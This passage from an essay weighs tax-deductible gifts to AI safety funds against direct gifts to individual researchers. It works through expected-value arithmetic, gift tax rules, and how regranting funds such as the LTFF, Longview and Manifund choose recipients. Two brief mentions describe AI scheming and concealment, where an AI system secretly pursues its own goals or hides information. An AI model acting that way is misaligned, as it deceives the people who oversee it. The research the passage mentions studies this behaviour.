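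The hardest part of applying the rule is knowing whether one gift is twice as good as another. EA Funds argues that gaps this large are common, reporting that donors typically think charities differ in impact by a factor of about 1.5 when the true figure is closer to 5 to 100. But a wide spread among all charities doesn't mean that two on a donor's shortlist differ that much, and nobody has comparable measurements for AI safety research.

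Donors also tend to overrate the projects that impress them most, because a chance overestimate is one reason a project stands out. Someone who thinks a project is twice as good as the alternative might reasonably cut that to 1.5 times. The project would still beat a gift that the donor could deduct at 24%, but not one with Gift Aid from a 40% taxpayer. The factor of two therefore leaves American donors a useful margin for error, but leaves British 40% taxpayers only a small one.

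Deductibility, which some donors take as a sign that a government has checked the organisation, involves only a limited check of legal status. The IRS warns that bogus charities often claim that gifts to them are deductible. A donor who gives outside the charitable system loses even that limited check and has to find out personally who will get the money.

People who have pledged a share of their income to charity may be able to give less if they get no tax relief. Giving What We Can, which runs the best-known pledge, lets members who don't expect deductions base it on their income after tax. Under a 10% pledge, someone who earns $100,000 and pays $25,000 in tax would then owe $7,500 instead of $10,000.

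### A worked choice between a researcher and a fund

Suppose an American donor itemises anyway, has already passed the floor with other gifts and has a marginal tax rate of 24%. Giving $5,000 to the Transformative AI Fund would cost them $3,800 after tax. For the same cost, they could give $3,800 directly to a former colleague who has left a job to study how AI models conceal information.

Suppose the fund's average grant does one unit of good per dollar. The donor thinks the colleague's work has a 40% chance of doing three units per dollar and a 60% chance of doing half a unit, so its expected value is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 1.5 units per dollar. The direct gift is then worth 5,700 units and the gift to the fund 5,000, so the donor should pay the colleague.

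The answer changes if the fund might have supported the colleague anyway. If it would have, the direct gift only frees the fund's money for another grant, which is worth 1 per dollar. If there is a 50% chance of this, the direct gift's expected value falls to 1.25 per dollar, or 4,750 units, and the fund is slightly better.

Leaving other funders aside, how confident a donor needs to be depends on their tax position. The American who deducts at 24% should pay the colleague if there is more than about a 33% chance that the work is three times as good. The threshold is 20% for someone who gets no relief on either gift, about 47% for a British 40% taxpayer, and 80% for a British taxpayer with an income of £110,000.

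A direct gift is also better for the recipient's taxes, because a grant from a fund may be taxable income. According to *Navigating Tax*, by the law firm Wood LLP, the recipient of a gift in the United States owes no income tax on it, and a donor can give each person $19,000 in 2026 before gift tax rules apply. But if the donor asks for particular work in return, the money may count as pay rather than a gift. A donor who gives one person $50,000 would have to report the $31,000 above the $19,000 exclusion, though few people ever owe gift tax because the lifetime exemption is so large.

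The gift also has to be big enough to make a difference. EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project runs. A gift of $3,800 is most useful if it pays for something complete, such as computing time or a trip to a conference, or fills the last gap in a budget.

*The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) makes the strongest case for direct gifts. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has advised a large AI safety funder on grants, thinks donors do best where they know something other funders don't, and recommends unconditional grants to individuals they trust, because people who don't have to keep justifying their work to funders can choose more ambitious projects. Mowshowitz's own blog depends on such support, so the recommendation comes from someone with both experience of the arrangement and a stake in it.

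Mowshowitz also warns that very good opportunities that everyone can easily assess have probably been funded already, so the ones left over may be worse than they look. The donor can test this by asking the colleague which funds they have applied to and what they were told. If no fund has seen the proposal, the donor may have found something others missed, but if three funds have turned it down, the donor should find out why before sending money. Mowshowitz considers regranting organisations a reasonable choice for small donors who don't want to do this research.

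### Whether the channels favour established organisations

Critics complain that these channels direct money to organisations that already have accounts, lawyers and a reputation. The most direct evidence is that a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund began to avoid some grants because they were legally difficult. But the same manager writes in *Closing the LTFF* that most of the fund's grants were well within what its parent charity could do, and considers the charity's caution reasonable.

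Longview's public fund, which is open to small donors, made six grants in 2025, all to organisations. Longview Philanthropy says it can use its private funds, which are for major donors, to support "higher-variance, ambitious, or confidential projects". But the private funds may also mainly support organisations. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that this private fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months and mentions no individuals.

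Compliance costs can't be the whole explanation, because Manifund can pay individuals and its regrantors still gave much of their money to groups. In the 2025 programme, the eight largest projects received about $1.1 million of the $2.0 million, and most of them were organisations or teams. According to Manifund, the regrantor Marius Hobbhahn had wanted to fund individuals who study scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, but instead gave $25,000, about half of the remaining budget, to Lightcone Infrastructure. Other regrantors wrote that Lightcone struggles to get money from the usual funders, so established groups aren't necessarily well funded.

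Defenders reply that the controls protect public money. Without them, two parents could each give $10,000 to the other's adult child and deduct it. Missouri Southern State University's *Personal Benefit from Transfers to Charity* describes a similar abuse, in which parents deducted private school tuition as a gift, and reports that the government has alleged criminal as well as civil liability in some cases. The risk of abuse is a good reason to have a charity decide who gets paid, but it doesn't justify a platform's $25,000 threshold or a sponsor's refusal to make legal grants abroad, which are business decisions about cost and risk. There seems to be no estimate of how much abuse the controls prevent or how much good work goes unfunded because of them.

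A second reply is that funds do reach individuals. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants, many of them small, and its successor takes applications from anyone. *Closing the LTFF* adds that other grantmakers have since set up large programmes for people who want to move into AI safety work. Manifund's record includes $900 for a student to present a paper at a conference. This is good evidence that small donors' money can reach people with no organisation behind them. But neither the fund's total nor Manifund's list separates individuals from organisations, so we can't tell from them what share individuals receive or whether it is shrinking.

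Letting donors deduct gifts to anyone might not spread the money more widely, because people who choose alone may favour well-publicised organisations, as EA Funds argues. A more convincing objection to the current limits on deductions concerns who chooses the recipients. A small donor who wants to pick a new researcher personally usually has to give from taxed income, but for most Americans who have already given $1,000 to charity that year, this costs no more than giving to another charity.
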